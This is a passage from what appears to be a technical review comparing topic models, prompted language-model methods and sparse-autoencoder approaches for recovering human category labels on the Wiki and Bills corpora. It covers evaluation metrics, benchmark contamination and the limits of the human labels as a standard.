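Most published results on Wiki and Bills are for methods that return groups of documents or concepts written in words. These methods recover much of the broad labelling and do better on Wiki than on Bills. The best scores on Bills have barely changed since 2023, although the language models these methods use have improved greatly.

### LDA and its neural rivals

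In 2022, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with four topic models that use neural networks. They ran every model on both corpora, with vocabularies of 5,000 and 15,000 words and with 25, 50, 100 and 200 topics. For each of these 16 combinations, they trained each model ten times with randomly chosen settings, because someone with an unlabelled collection has no reliable way to pick the best settings.

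They then compared each document's most probable topic with its narrowest label. With the larger vocabulary, they made 24 comparisons across both corpora, four numbers of topics and three scores. LDA had the highest average, or tied for it, in 20 of them, and all four exceptions were at 200 topics. On Bills with 50 topics, LDA had an adjusted Rand index of 0.34, while the neural models ranged from 0.16 to 0.26. Its lead on Wiki was small, at 0.32 against 0.26 to 0.31 for the neural models.

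LDA's topics also changed less from run to run. Hoyle and colleagues paired topics from different runs and measured how much their ranked word lists differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no words in common. LDA's average distance ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 across 16 set-ups, and was lower than every neural model's in each one. For example, LDA's storm topic kept top words such as "storm", "tropical" and "hurricane" across runs, while one neural model's changed to words such as "extratropical" and "southwestward".

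Random settings may be unfair to models that need careful tuning. To check this, Hoyle and colleagues found the settings that matched the labels best on one corpus and used them on the other. With these settings, one neural model was competitive with LDA when the vocabulary was small, but LDA still did better in most set-ups. Combining a model's ten runs into one set of topics gave better results than the median run in 97% of cases.

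### TopicGPT and the number of topics

TopicGPT, from 2023, replaced word counts with a prompted language model. GPT-4 reads sample documents one at a time, along with a list of topics that starts with two examples written by the researchers. For each document, it picks a topic from the list or adds a new one with a short name and a one-sentence description. The system then merges near-duplicate topics and deletes rare ones. Finally, GPT-3.5-turbo assigns each test document to a topic and quotes a passage to support its choice.

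GPT-4 generated 31 topics for Wiki and 79 for Bills, and the merging and deleting reduced these to 22 and 24. *TopicGPT* uses the broad labels to compare these final topics with those of LDA and BERTopic models that have the same number of topics. On Wiki, TopicGPT's harmonic purity (the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity) was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for LDA and 0.58 for BERTopic. On Bills, the scores were 0.57, 0.52 and 0.39.

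Giving each method the same number of topics doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. With 79 topics on Bills, LDA's harmonic purity was 0.39, while TopicGPT's was 0.57, the same as with 24 topics. TopicGPT probably put most bills into a few large topics, so the extra topics made little difference. LDA tends to spread documents across all its topics, which breaks up the broad categories.

An appendix to the paper reports results for different numbers of LDA topics. With 15 topics on Wiki, LDA's harmonic purity rose to 0.67 and its adjusted Rand index rose to 0.58, close to TopicGPT's index of 0.60. TopicGPT had a clearer advantage on Bills, where its adjusted Rand index was 0.40 and LDA's was at most 0.32.

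Three people, including the paper's lead author, also matched each topic to the human labels without looking at which documents the topic contained. They counted topics that were too broad, too narrow or repeated, as well as labels that no topic covered. The table shows the average share of these problems.

| Corpus | LDA | TopicGPT before merging and deleting | TopicGPT's final topics |
|---|---|---|---|
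| Wiki | 62.4% (31 topics) | 39.8% (31 topics) | 30.3% (22 topics) |
| Bills | 80.2% (79 topics) | 70.1% (79 topics) | 31.9% (24 topics) |

The LDA column is most comparable to the middle column, because both have the same number of topics. Bills had 79 topics for 21 labels, so many topics had to be too narrow, whichever method produced them. Nobody counted the problems for an LDA model with 24 topics, so the fall to 31.9% may be due more to the shorter list than to TopicGPT. The three people also disagreed widely, with figures of 50.0%, 8.3% and 37.5% for the final Bills topics.

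Changing the prompts or the sample of bills had a modest effect on harmonic purity, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.57, although the number of topics ranged from 73 to 147. Weaker language models could not generate usable topics. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 151 topics, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced 1,418, most of them far too specific.

### Good names and good groups

In 2024, Lam and colleagues tested whether LLooM's concepts covered the broad labels by name. They ran each method ten times on each corpus and reported the average share of labels covered.

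| Method | Wiki | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| LLooM | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted directly | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BERTopic | 0.63 | 0.29 |

On Bills, LLooM's lead over both other methods was statistically significant. On Wiki, the only significant difference was between BERTopic and an older version of GPT-4, which scored 0.83.

LLooM and the directly prompted models used the same instructions for proposing concepts. The direct prompts contained whole documents, while LLooM first condensed the documents and grouped similar excerpts. LLooM's advantage on Bills therefore came from this preparation or from its longer list of concepts, since this score doesn't penalise length.

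Zhong and colleagues evaluated both names and groups. Their method represents each concept as a direction in document embedding space and adjusts the directions until they divide the collection well. It shows GPT-3.5 some documents sorted by how closely they match a direction and asks what the best matches have in common. It keeps the description that works best, then tries to replace the least useful concept, and repeats this step ten times.

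The baselines included plain prompting, in which a language model reads sample documents and lists concepts, and GoalEx, an earlier system designed for clustering. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | F1, Bills | F1, Wiki | Name similarity, Bills | Name similarity, Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| GoalEx | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Full method without the replacement step | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
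| Full method | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On Bills, plain prompting produced names almost as close to the labels as the full method did, but its F1 was about a third as high. Its concepts sounded like policy topics but didn't divide the bills the way the coders had. Comparing names alone would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

The full method's F1 of 0.45 on Bills looks better when compared with the score of a language model that is given the topics. In one experiment by Gunes and colleagues, GPT-4o sorted bill titles into the 21 policy topics with a mean F1 of about 0.64. The comparison is rough because the texts and models were different. Rare topics also lower both averages. Only 23 of the 32,661 bills are labelled Culture, so a random sample of 2,048, the size Zhong and colleagues used, would contain one or two. A method that missed Culture but matched the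 other 20 topics perfectly would have a mean F1 of 0.95.

### Newer studies

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, reran several of these methods on 11,327 bills. LDA had an adjusted Rand index of 0.27, ahead of TopicGPT at 0.23 and LLooM at 0.16. LLooM's normalised mutual information was only 0.14, compared with 0.47 for LDA, even though LLooM had covered most of the Bills topics by name in the earlier test. Li and colleagues attribute LLooM's low scores to information lost when it repeatedly summarises the documents. Another likely reason is that LLooM lets a bill match several concepts, while these scores require each bill to be in one group.

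Another experiment tested whether the topics helped people. Groups of 15 participants answered questions about the bills, such as what land-use policies have in common, before and after using one of four tools. Answers improved in every group, with no significant difference between the tools on automatic measures of quality. However, human judges preferred answers from participants who had used a tool based on a language model to answers from those who had used LDA. The judges were probably responding to something that agreement with the labels doesn't measure, such as how easy the topics are to read.

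*TopicMerge* (Raffel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Its system divides the documents into 80 small clusters by embedding similarity, and a language model names each cluster from 32 varied examples. The model then decides whether to merge pairs of neighbouring clusters, using the names of other nearby clusters as context. Merging stops when the model approves no more pairs. The system needed 562 prompts for Wiki and 645 for Bills, at least 92% fewer than methods that prompt a model about every document.

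The next table gives the scores on broad labels, using harmonic purity (HP), the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalised mutual information (NMI). LiSA is a 2025 system in which a language model guides the clustering. The scores for LiSA and LDA come from the TopicMerge paper.

| Method | Wiki HP | Wiki ARI | Wiki NMI | Bills HP | Bills ARI | Bills NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
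| TopicGPT before merging and deleting | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| TopicGPT's final topics | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| LiSA | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| TopicMerge with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| TopicMerge with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

On Wiki, TopicMerge clearly leads on the adjusted Rand index. On Bills, it does no better than TopicGPT did in 2023. Raffel and colleagues describe their Bills result as the best so far, but they compare it only with TopicGPT's final topics. TopicGPT's initial topics, before any were merged or deleted, had almost identical scores.

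LDA does much better on Wiki here than in the TopicGPT tests, and it matches or beats TopicGPT on two of the three scores. So a different LDA set-up can remove most of TopicGPT's apparent advantage on that corpus. The TopicGPT scores come from its own paper, so they reflect what 2023 models could do. Nobody has run TopicGPT with a 2026 model for this comparison.

The lack of progress on Bills may start with the embeddings. Before any merging, TopicMerge's 80 small clusters had a purity of 0.88 on Wiki but only 0.72 on Bills, which means that more than a quarter of the bills had a different label from the most common one in their cluster. Merging clusters can't separate these bills from the others, however good the language model is. Unreliable labels probably don't explain the low purity, because coders rarely disagree about broad topics.

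### Broad and narrow labels

Most tests of prompted language models use only the broad labels. The best comparison of both levels comes from *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions*, which trained decision trees to predict each bill's topic and subtopic from the output of a discovery method. The table shows class-balanced accuracy for selected methods. This is the percentage of bills classified correctly in each category, averaged across categories with equal weight.

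| Method | Broad topic | Subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| LDA | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| BERTopic | 52.9 | 27.6 |
| TopicGPT, best version | 55.8 | 22.6 |
| Instruct-LF with GPT-3.5 | 51.5 | 31.1 |
| Instruct-LF with GPT-4o | 52.4 | 29.3 |

Every method did much worse on subtopics. Having more labels to choose from explains only part of the drop. Always choosing the same label should give a class-balanced accuracy of about 5% with 21 topics and 1% with 114 subtopics, so the higher figures in the first row are probably ordinary accuracy. Starting from these 5% and 1% baselines, Instruct-LF with GPT-3.5 covered 49% of the distance to a perfect score on broad topics and 30% on subtopics. Some of the remaining drop must come from the labels themselves, since human coders also agree less often on subtopics.

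TopicGPT's large drop is partly due to how it describes documents. If it gives a bill only the topic "Health", a classifier can't tell whether the bill concerns health insurance or mental health. TopicGPT can also generate subtopics, but its paper gives examples of them without scoring them against the labels. Instruct-LF has an advantage here because it gives each bill a separate value for each of many detailed factors.

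GPT-4o did not consistently improve on GPT-3.5, and TopicGPT got its best scores with GPT-3.5. People who compared the methods' output for Bills had no overwhelming favourite. In 50 comparisons where they could choose more than one method, they chose Instruct-LF 26 times, BERTopic 22 times, LDA 18 times and TopicGPT twice.

LDA's best adjusted Rand index on Wiki also drops, from 0.58 for broad labels in the TopicGPT tests to 0.37 for narrow labels in the experiments by Hoyle and colleagues. Normalised mutual information barely changes, at 0.69 and 0.71, probably because this measure tends to rise with the number of groups.

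On Bills, LDA's best adjusted Rand index was 0.32 for broad labels and 0.34 for narrow ones. This score depends mostly on the large subtopics, so LDA could have missed most of the small ones.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

A language model's training data may have contained the test documents, their labels or both. This problem, called contamination, could let the model recall the categories instead of discovering them. The TopicGPT paper therefore treats its Wiki result as a best case. It notes that the system didn't copy the Wiki labels word for word and that its scores were far from perfect, but neither fact rules out a smaller benefit from contamination.

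Lam and colleagues see signs of contamination in their results. Label coverage was 26 percentage points lower on Bills than on Wiki for directly prompted GPT-4 Turbo, but only 7 points lower for LLooM. They suggest that GPT-4 Turbo had memorized which Wikipedia articles belong to which categories. Memorization would be less likely for Bills, whose labels and text come from separate sources. It would also help LLooM less, because LLooM rewrites the text before identifying concepts.

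However, methods that can't have memorized the labels show a similar gap, so Bills would be harder than Wiki even without contamination. BERTopic describes its topics only with words taken from the documents, yet its coverage fell by 34 points, more than GPT-4 Turbo's. LDA is even stronger evidence because it learns only from the collection it is given. In the TopicGPT tests, LDA's best adjusted Rand index was 0.26 lower on Bills than on Wiki, compared with a difference of 0.20 for TopicGPT's final topics.

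The design of the LLooM test could also explain why GPT-4 Turbo fell further than LLooM. The test had 28 labels for Bills and 15 for Wiki, so if GPT-4 Turbo returned about 20 concepts from a single prompt, it could cover every Wiki label but not every Bills label. LLooM works through many groups of excerpts, which gives it more chances to produce a concept for each label. The Bills sample also had seven or eight documents per label, about half as many as the Wiki sample, so each topic had less weight in a long prompt.

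A model may also know the names of the categories without remembering any documents. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the topics in Bills without showing it any bills, and more than 95% of the topics it named were among the human labels. When they asked about a set of synthetic science fiction stories, none of its topics matched. GPT-4 might have seen the codebook, or it might have guessed topics such as health, defence and education, as anyone familiar with American politics would. The 95% figure is the share of GPT-4's topics that were correct, so it doesn't show how many of the labels GPT-4 covered.

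Such knowledge helps most in tests that compare only names. The plain prompting results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that it helps less with a grouping score.

Prompts can also contain some of the answers. TopicMerge gives its language model two or three example labels from the dataset to show how broad the topics should be. TopicGPT's prompts for Bills use trade and agriculture as examples, both of which are policy areas in the codebook. The effect was small for TopicGPT, whose harmonic purity on Bills fell from 0.57 to 0.55 with the prompts written for Wiki.

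Keeping text and labels separate offers less protection against memorisation in newer models, because Hoyle and colleagues released their processed data in 2022 and Li and colleagues have since posted a version of Bills online. Raffel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini models may have seen the benchmark data. If the models did memorise the labels, it has not helped them much on Bills, where scores are about the same as in 2023.

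The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to repeat the LLooM test with 15 Bills topics and as many documents per topic as in Wiki. If GPT-4 Turbo then covered about the same share of labels on both corpora, the number of labels would explain the gap. Researchers could also ask each model for topics before showing it any documents, and count only the additional labels it finds after reading them.

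To test whether a language model has memorized particular bills, researchers could compare its score on older bills with its score on bills introduced after its training data ends, once coders have labelled them. Both sets would need the same mix of topics. Researchers would also need to run LDA on both sets, because the newer bills might be harder to group. If only the language model did worse on the newer bills, its memory of the older ones would be the likely reason.

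New bills would still cover familiar policy topics, so testing on them wouldn't remove the advantage a model gets from having category names in its training data. Removing it would require a labelling scheme that couldn't be inferred from that data, such as one written for a particular research question and kept private. For Wikipedia, researchers would need articles created after the training data ends. Articles that editors had only recently rated as good wouldn't be enough, since the training data could include earlier versions.

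## Results for sparse autoencoders and other methods that read a model's representations

Published results for SAEs on Wiki and Bills seem to conflict. An SAE trained on document embeddings recovered narrow categories better than a topic model did. But an SAE trained on a language model's activations found fewer of the labelled concepts than did an agent that searches a database of stored activations. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including how they get from individual tokens to a whole document.

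### From tokens to documents

People label a whole article or bill, but a language model computes a separate activation vector for every token. An average Wiki article has one narrow label and more than 3,000 vectors. To compare a method's output with the labels, a researcher has to reduce those vectors to a single description of the document, and every way of doing this loses information.

Balasubramanian and Feizi average the vectors over all the tokens in a passage because they want concepts that run through all of it. A concept that appears in only one sentence almost disappears from the average.

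The order of averaging and encoding also affects an SAE's results. In a made-up example, suppose that before the SAE removes weak values, a feature has a value of 30 on 4 of a passage's 200 tokens and −1 on the other 196. Encoding each token first sets the −1 values to zero, so the feature's average is 4 × 30 / 200 = 0.6. Averaging the activations first gives (120 − 196) / 200 = −0.38, which the SAE sets to zero. Balasubramanian and Feizi average first, so their SAE can miss a feature that is very strong on only a few tokens.

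Taking a feature's maximum over all tokens keeps such brief concepts, but a stray activation on one token then counts as much as the document's main theme. Stray activations are also more likely in long documents. A feature that fires wrongly on one token in 10,000 will do so at least once in about 29% of average-length Wiki articles, but only 3% of average-length bill summaries.

A third option is to count. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, count the tokens on which each feature is unusually strong:

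count of feature i in a document = number of tokens where αᵢ > qᵢ

Here αᵢ is the feature's value on a token, and qᵢ is the 80th percentile of its non-zero values on the SAE's training data. The count measures how widespread a feature is within the document. But a value just above the threshold counts the same as one ten times higher, and the tokens' positions in the document don't affect the count.

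Training the SAE on document embeddings avoids the problem, because each document then has only one vector. But the SAE can then learn only from what the embedding preserves of the document, and its features can't be traced to particular sentences. The features describe the embedding model, so they provide no evidence about how a model that writes text represents the same concepts.

### How HypotheSAEs works

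Movva and colleagues use document embeddings in HypotheSAEs, which has three steps. The first is to train an SAE on the embeddings without using any labels. If e is a document's embedding, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise ‖e − ê‖² plus a small term that brings unused features back into use.

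The researcher chooses the total number of features, M, and the maximum number that can be active per document, k. Movva and colleagues used 32 features for Wiki-5 and 64 for Wiki-15 and Bills-5, with at most four active per document. A larger M tends to give narrower features. For example, an SAE with 16 features might have a single feature for restaurant reviews that mention price, while an SAE with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices.

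The second step selects features with a logistic regression that predicts the merged label. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values makes many coefficients exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until the number of features with nonzero coefficients equals the number of concepts wanted, such as five for Wiki-5.

In the third step, GPT-4o names each selected feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly. It proposes three names, and the program keeps the one that best separates the two groups.

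Movva and colleagues justify this procedure with a theorem. Let Y be the merged label, let Z be 1 when a feature is active, and let Ẑ be 1 when the feature's name fits the document. The separation of a feature is the difference it makes to the label:

S(Z) = |P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)|

S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the name. The theorem limits how far apart the two can be:

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

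Precision here is the share of documents fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating documents that fit the name. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.80, its name has precision and recall of 0.9, and the feature and name each apply to 5% of documents. The right-hand side is then 0.1 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11, so the name's separation must be at least 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69.

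The program can therefore search for predictive features, which takes little compute, and ask a language model to name only those. But the theorem applies only to how well a concept predicts the merged label. A feature that was active on every article about storms or roads could have high separation and an accurate name without distinguishing the two categories.

The choice of name for each feature makes a large difference. In an experiment on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features and scored how well each name fitted its feature. The best-fitting names together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, compared with 61% for the worst-fitting names.

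### HypotheSAEs against three other methods

The table compares HypotheSAEs with BERTopic and two methods based on language models. NLParam is Zhong and colleagues' method, adapted to predict a label. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks it what distinguishes them, and uses the examples it gets wrong to prompt new ideas. "Name" is the average similarity between the discovered and reference names.

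| Test and score | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5, F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wiki-15, F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Bills-5, F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Wiki-5, name | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wiki-15, name | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bills-5, name | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Wiki-5, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
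| Wiki-15, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills-5, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs has the highest score in eight of the nine rows. BERTopic scores higher in the other, name similarity on Bills-5, by 0.88 to 0.78. This difference is small because each figure averages only five pairs of names, so rating one pair "related" instead of "the same" takes 0.5 off that pair's score and 0.10 off the average.

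BERTopic is the most informative comparison for SAEs. Both methods used the same embeddings, selected concepts with a sparse regression and named them with GPT-4o. The main difference is that BERTopic puts each document in at most one cluster, while an SAE can describe it with several features. Using several features seems to help on Wiki, where HypotheSAEs leads by 0.10 and 0.07 in F1, but its lead on Bills-5 is only 0.02.

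NLParam did much worse here than in its own paper, where its mean F1 was 0.51 on Wiki and 0.45 on Bills. Those experiments grouped documents by broad topic without a merged label. In this comparison, NLParam trained a small neural network to predict the merged label and then named the network's units. Training on that label doesn't push the network to separate hurricanes from battles, because a unit that responds to both predicts the label just as well. HypotheSAEs learns its features before it uses the label, which probably explains much of its advantage.

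HypoGeniC had a further handicap. It used GPT-4o-mini to propose concepts, following its default settings, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o.

HypotheSAEs was also far cheaper than the two methods based on language models. On a collection of congressional speeches, it cost $1.29, compared with $69.92 for NLParam and $11.02 for HypoGeniC, even though those two methods used less than a fifth as much training data. BERTopic cost $0.19.

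### A near miss on road articles

Two of the five concepts that HypotheSAEs found on Wiki-5 matched their category names. The other three were too broad or too narrow. For the category of roads in the northeastern United States, HypotheSAEs returned "is about a New York State Route", which had an F1 of 0.71.

If every article that fitted this concept was in the category, the concept covered about 55% of the category. Ten articles picked at random from the category would then all be about New York only about once in 400 tries, so the examples GPT-4o saw were probably not typical of the category. The feature may have been strongest on New York routes, or the weakly activating examples may have included roads in nearby states, which would have encouraged GPT-4o to choose a name that excluded them.

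To find out whether the feature or its name was at fault, a researcher could score the feature's own values against the category. Movva and colleagues did a similar analysis on three other datasets by measuring predictive performance after each step. The largest loss came from a different step each time:

- On news headlines, replacing the embeddings with SAE features lowered AUROC by 0.08.
- On restaurant reviews, replacing the feature values with names lowered the share of variation explained by 6 percentage points.
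- On congressional speeches, the only loss came from keeping just 20 of the 4,096 features.

They don't report this breakdown for Wiki or Bills, so the low F1 scores there could come from either the features or the names.

### How the labels guide HypotheSAEs

HypotheSAEs uses the merged label to select features, as described above, and to set the size of the SAE. Movva and colleagues tried different values of M and k and kept the pair with the best AUROC on the 2,000 labelled validation documents.

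Using labels to select features and tune the SAE is fair for a method designed to explain a known outcome. A researcher studying why people click on headlines, for example, would have click data for both steps. Someone exploring a collection with no outcome to explain would have no such data for either step.

The way Movva and colleagues chose examples for naming is harder to defend. They drew strongly activating examples from the top fifth on Wiki and the top half on Bills, instead of the usual top tenth, to match the breadth of the labels.

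By a rough calculation, the wider ranges meant that GPT-4o was given examples from groups not much smaller than the hidden categories. In the Wiki-5 SAE, at most 4 of the 32 features are active for each article, so the average feature is active on up to 12.5% of articles. The top fifth of those is at most 2.5% of the collection, while the average target category covers 3.0%. On Bills-5, the average feature is active on up to 6.3% of bills, and the top half of those is at most 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for the average category. The usual top tenth would have covered at most 1.3% of articles and 0.6% of bills.

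### Reading concepts from averaged activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi set a different task. They took 200 documents each from Bills and Wiki and averaged Gemma-2-9B's activations over each passage. Each method then had to list the five main concepts in that average. The task used no merged label, and no method could compare one test passage with another.

Their own system, HARP, has a GPT-4o-mini agent that searches a database of activations from about 3,900 general documents. For each passage, it works as follows:

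1. The agent retrieves the stored activations most similar to the passage's average activation a, along with the text around each one.
2. It looks for a theme in those texts, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. It can also subtract the average of some counterexamples.
4. It removes the theme by computing a′ = a − (a·u)u.
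5. It searches again with a′. If the theme no longer appears in the results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for another.

The search also excludes the ten directions in which the stored activations vary most, because these mainly reflect generic properties of text and would produce uninformative matches.

The SAE in the comparison has about 131,000 features and was the largest publicly available for this model. The researchers scored each active feature as c × log(1/f), where c is its value and f is how often it is active in general, which favours strong and unusual features. GPT-5-nano then turned the existing descriptions of the top features into a list of concepts. The third method was an activation oracle based on Gemma.

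GPT-5-mini first compared the lists with the passage, scoring each concept's importance and the whole list's coverage from 0 to 5. It then compared them with the human labels. It counted a concept as correct if it was even partly related to a label, and gave each list 1 for covering all the labels, 0.5 for some and 0 for none.

HARP had the highest importance and coverage on both corpora, whether the judge used the passages or the labels. Balasubramanian and Feizi put its gain in coverage at 1.9 and 1.6 times, apparently over the SAE and the oracle respectively.

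A concept such as "regulatory text" would get at most 1 out of 5 for importance to a bill, because it could describe almost any bill. Broad concepts can do better in the comparison with labels, where being partly related is enough. HARP led in both kinds of judgement, so it is unlikely to have won only because one judge favoured its level of detail.

The SAE's descriptions were often vague, which lowered its importance scores. The oracle's main problem was repetition. In each five-concept list, an average of 24% of the concepts after the first on Bills and 31% on Wiki were near-duplicates of an earlier one, such as "fishing" after "fisheries", or about one per list. The rate was below about 10% for both HARP and the SAE. Duplicates received no credit for importance and left less room for other concepts.

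HARP initially failed on legal text. Its database contained so few legal documents that the nearest stored activations had nothing to do with a bill's subject. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this.

Balasubramanian and Feizi present this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE or oracle would need retraining to fill a similar gap. This is a practical benefit, but it means that the Bills results, unlike the Wiki results, compare a system adapted to legal text with two that were not.

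HARP's instructions may also have helped it match the labels. They specify concepts at the same level of abstraction as a list of examples, which includes "Education", "Law and Crime", "Warfare" and "Castles". "Education" and "Law and Crime" are also topics in the Bills codebook. The oracle's prompt also specified the type of concepts to return, so the oracle may have had similar help. Any benefit should be smaller when the judge compares concepts with the passage instead of the labels.

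The methods also used different language models. HARP's agent could take up to 25 steps for each passage, while GPT-5-nano read the SAE's feature descriptions and could not investigate further. An agent that could look up examples of each SAE feature might have produced less vague concepts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe SAEs and oracles as "lossy" databases, which compress their training data and can lose some of it. They argue that if searching uncompressed examples works better, these methods have not yet extracted anything beyond what their training data contains.

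The results support this for the kinds of concepts in Wiki and Bills. But a topic such as agriculture is easy to guess from passages with similar activations, so a method has little chance on this test to show that it can find concepts retrieval would miss. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for benchmarks that require methods to find such concepts.

### Topic models built on SAE features

Topic models can use SAE features in place of words. Zheng and colleagues built versions of LDA, BERTopic and a neural topic model called ETM that do this. They removed SAE features for things like grammar, formatting and programming, which left about 8,750, then ran each document through Gemma-2-9B and counted the strong activations of the remaining features. The models performed poorly without this filtering.

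In this version of LDA, each topic is a set of probabilities over features, and its description comes from the features with the highest probabilities. For example, one feature in a Bills topic is described as "specific legal terms and conditions related to immigration status".

Zheng and colleagues tested models with 100 topics against the narrowest labels in both corpora. The SAE versions matched the labels about as well as the models based on words, probably because both kinds of model found mostly the same topics. When the researchers paired the topics of the two LDA versions by how similarly they were distributed across documents, more than 70% of the pairs on Bills and Wiki had a correlation of at least 0.5, compared with almost none on short Reddit comments and poems.

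SAE features may add little on collections whose subjects have distinctive vocabulary. They may be more useful for style or emotion, but the subject labels in Wiki and Bills can't be used to test that.

In a study, 68 participants each read ten documents and ranked the topics that five models had assigned to each document. On Wiki, an SAE version came first both when participants saw lists of words or feature descriptions and when they saw one-sentence summaries. The summaries make the comparison fairer because they put all the topics in the same format.

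On poems, an SAE version again came first with the lists. BERTopic came first with the summaries, but its lead over the best SAE version was not significant.

The participants judged how well topics described individual documents, while the label scores measure how well topics group documents. A model can improve its descriptions without changing the groups, so the preference on Wiki is consistent with the similar label scores.

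Joh and Yu's version of LDA, which also counts SAE features, gave the mixed results described in the section on class imbalance.

Girrbach and Akata (2026) go further in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, arguing that an SAE already is a topic model. They start with an LDA-based account of how a document's embedding could arise. Each document has a mixture of topics θ, and each topic has a direction in embedding space. The embedding is the sum of many small contributions, each of which comes from one topic, chosen according to θ, and points in roughly that topic's direction.

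As the contributions become smaller and more numerous, the embedding D approaches

D = Wa + noise, with a = sθ

where the columns of W are the topic directions and s is the total strength of the contributions. Finding the most probable topic strengths for a given embedding then means minimising

‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β‖a‖₁

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β controls how strongly the model favours small values of s. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the standard SAE objective from the first section, with λ = 2σ²β. The derivation also assumes that the topics' strengths are independent of one another and that all topic mixtures are equally likely in advance.

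On this view, a feature is a theme that combines with others to explain a document. It need not control the model's behaviour, so it would be less surprising if SAE features worked poorly for steering.

The derivation shows that the SAE objective suits documents that are mixtures of themes, but not that real embeddings arise this way or that the themes match human categories. Girrbach and Akata tested their topics on other text collections with language models as judges, so the match with human labels remains untested.

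### Discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones

Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Researchers who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe, or ask a language model whether a text contains it. SAE features compete poorly with these tools because they are learned without targeting that concept. When the concept is unknown, researchers have no examples to train on, so even a rough feature is useful if it leads them to the right name.

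There is fairly strong evidence that SAEs are weak on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to ordinary ones did not meaningfully improve results. On AxBench, the SAE scored well below HARP, even though the benchmark's concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's own features.

Steering gave a similar result. Balasubramanian and Feizi added each concept's direction to Gemma's activations as it wrote. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, followed the original instruction and read fluently. The combined score was 0.20 for HARP's directions and 0.02 for the SAE's. Only one of the ten SAE features scored above zero at any steering strength. HARP's score was also low because steering strongly enough to express a concept often damaged the text.

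The evidence that SAEs are good at discovery is less consistent. HypotheSAEs is the main support, and the same five researchers wrote both papers. Its results on Wiki and Bills are only indirect evidence, since the people running the test already knew the concepts.

The HypotheSAEs experiment on congressional speeches comes closer to real discovery. An earlier study listed 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 concepts from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the concepts remained significant predictors after controlling for the phrases.

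Some of these concepts also clarified the earlier findings. Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the phrase alone doesn't show the speaker's attitude. HypotheSAEs returned a concept about criticising oil companies.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to the SAE. HypotheSAEs also depends on good embeddings, a sparse regression and a capable language model for naming. With the same three components, BERTopic came within 0.02 of HypotheSAEs' F1 on Bills-5. A more direct test would change only the SAE, replacing it with a simpler way of finding directions in the embeddings, such as principal component analysis.

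Two results from Balasubramanian and Feizi count against a general claim that SAEs are good at discovery. Their SAE did worse than HARP on Wiki and Bills, where the methods had to find the concepts themselves. It also did worst at finding secret words in 20 versions of Gemma, each of which other researchers had trained to hint at a particular word without stating it. Given an activation from the model, the oracle named the word or something closely related in about 80% of attempts, HARP in 73% and the SAE in 51%. HARP made only one database search per attempt.

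Peng and colleagues could reply that these tests examine what a single activation contains, while HypotheSAEs is meant to find patterns across thousands of documents. The SAE in these tests also used ready-made descriptions and was not trained on the documents being studied. These objections are reasonable, but they narrow the claim that can be made for SAEs. The best evidence so far is for small SAEs trained on a researcher's own documents and used to explain an outcome they have already measured.

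## Whether the human labels are the right standard

The tests described so far treat disagreement with Wikipedia's editors or the coders of congressional bills as error. This is fair only if a good method should reproduce their categories, and there are several reasons to doubt that it should.

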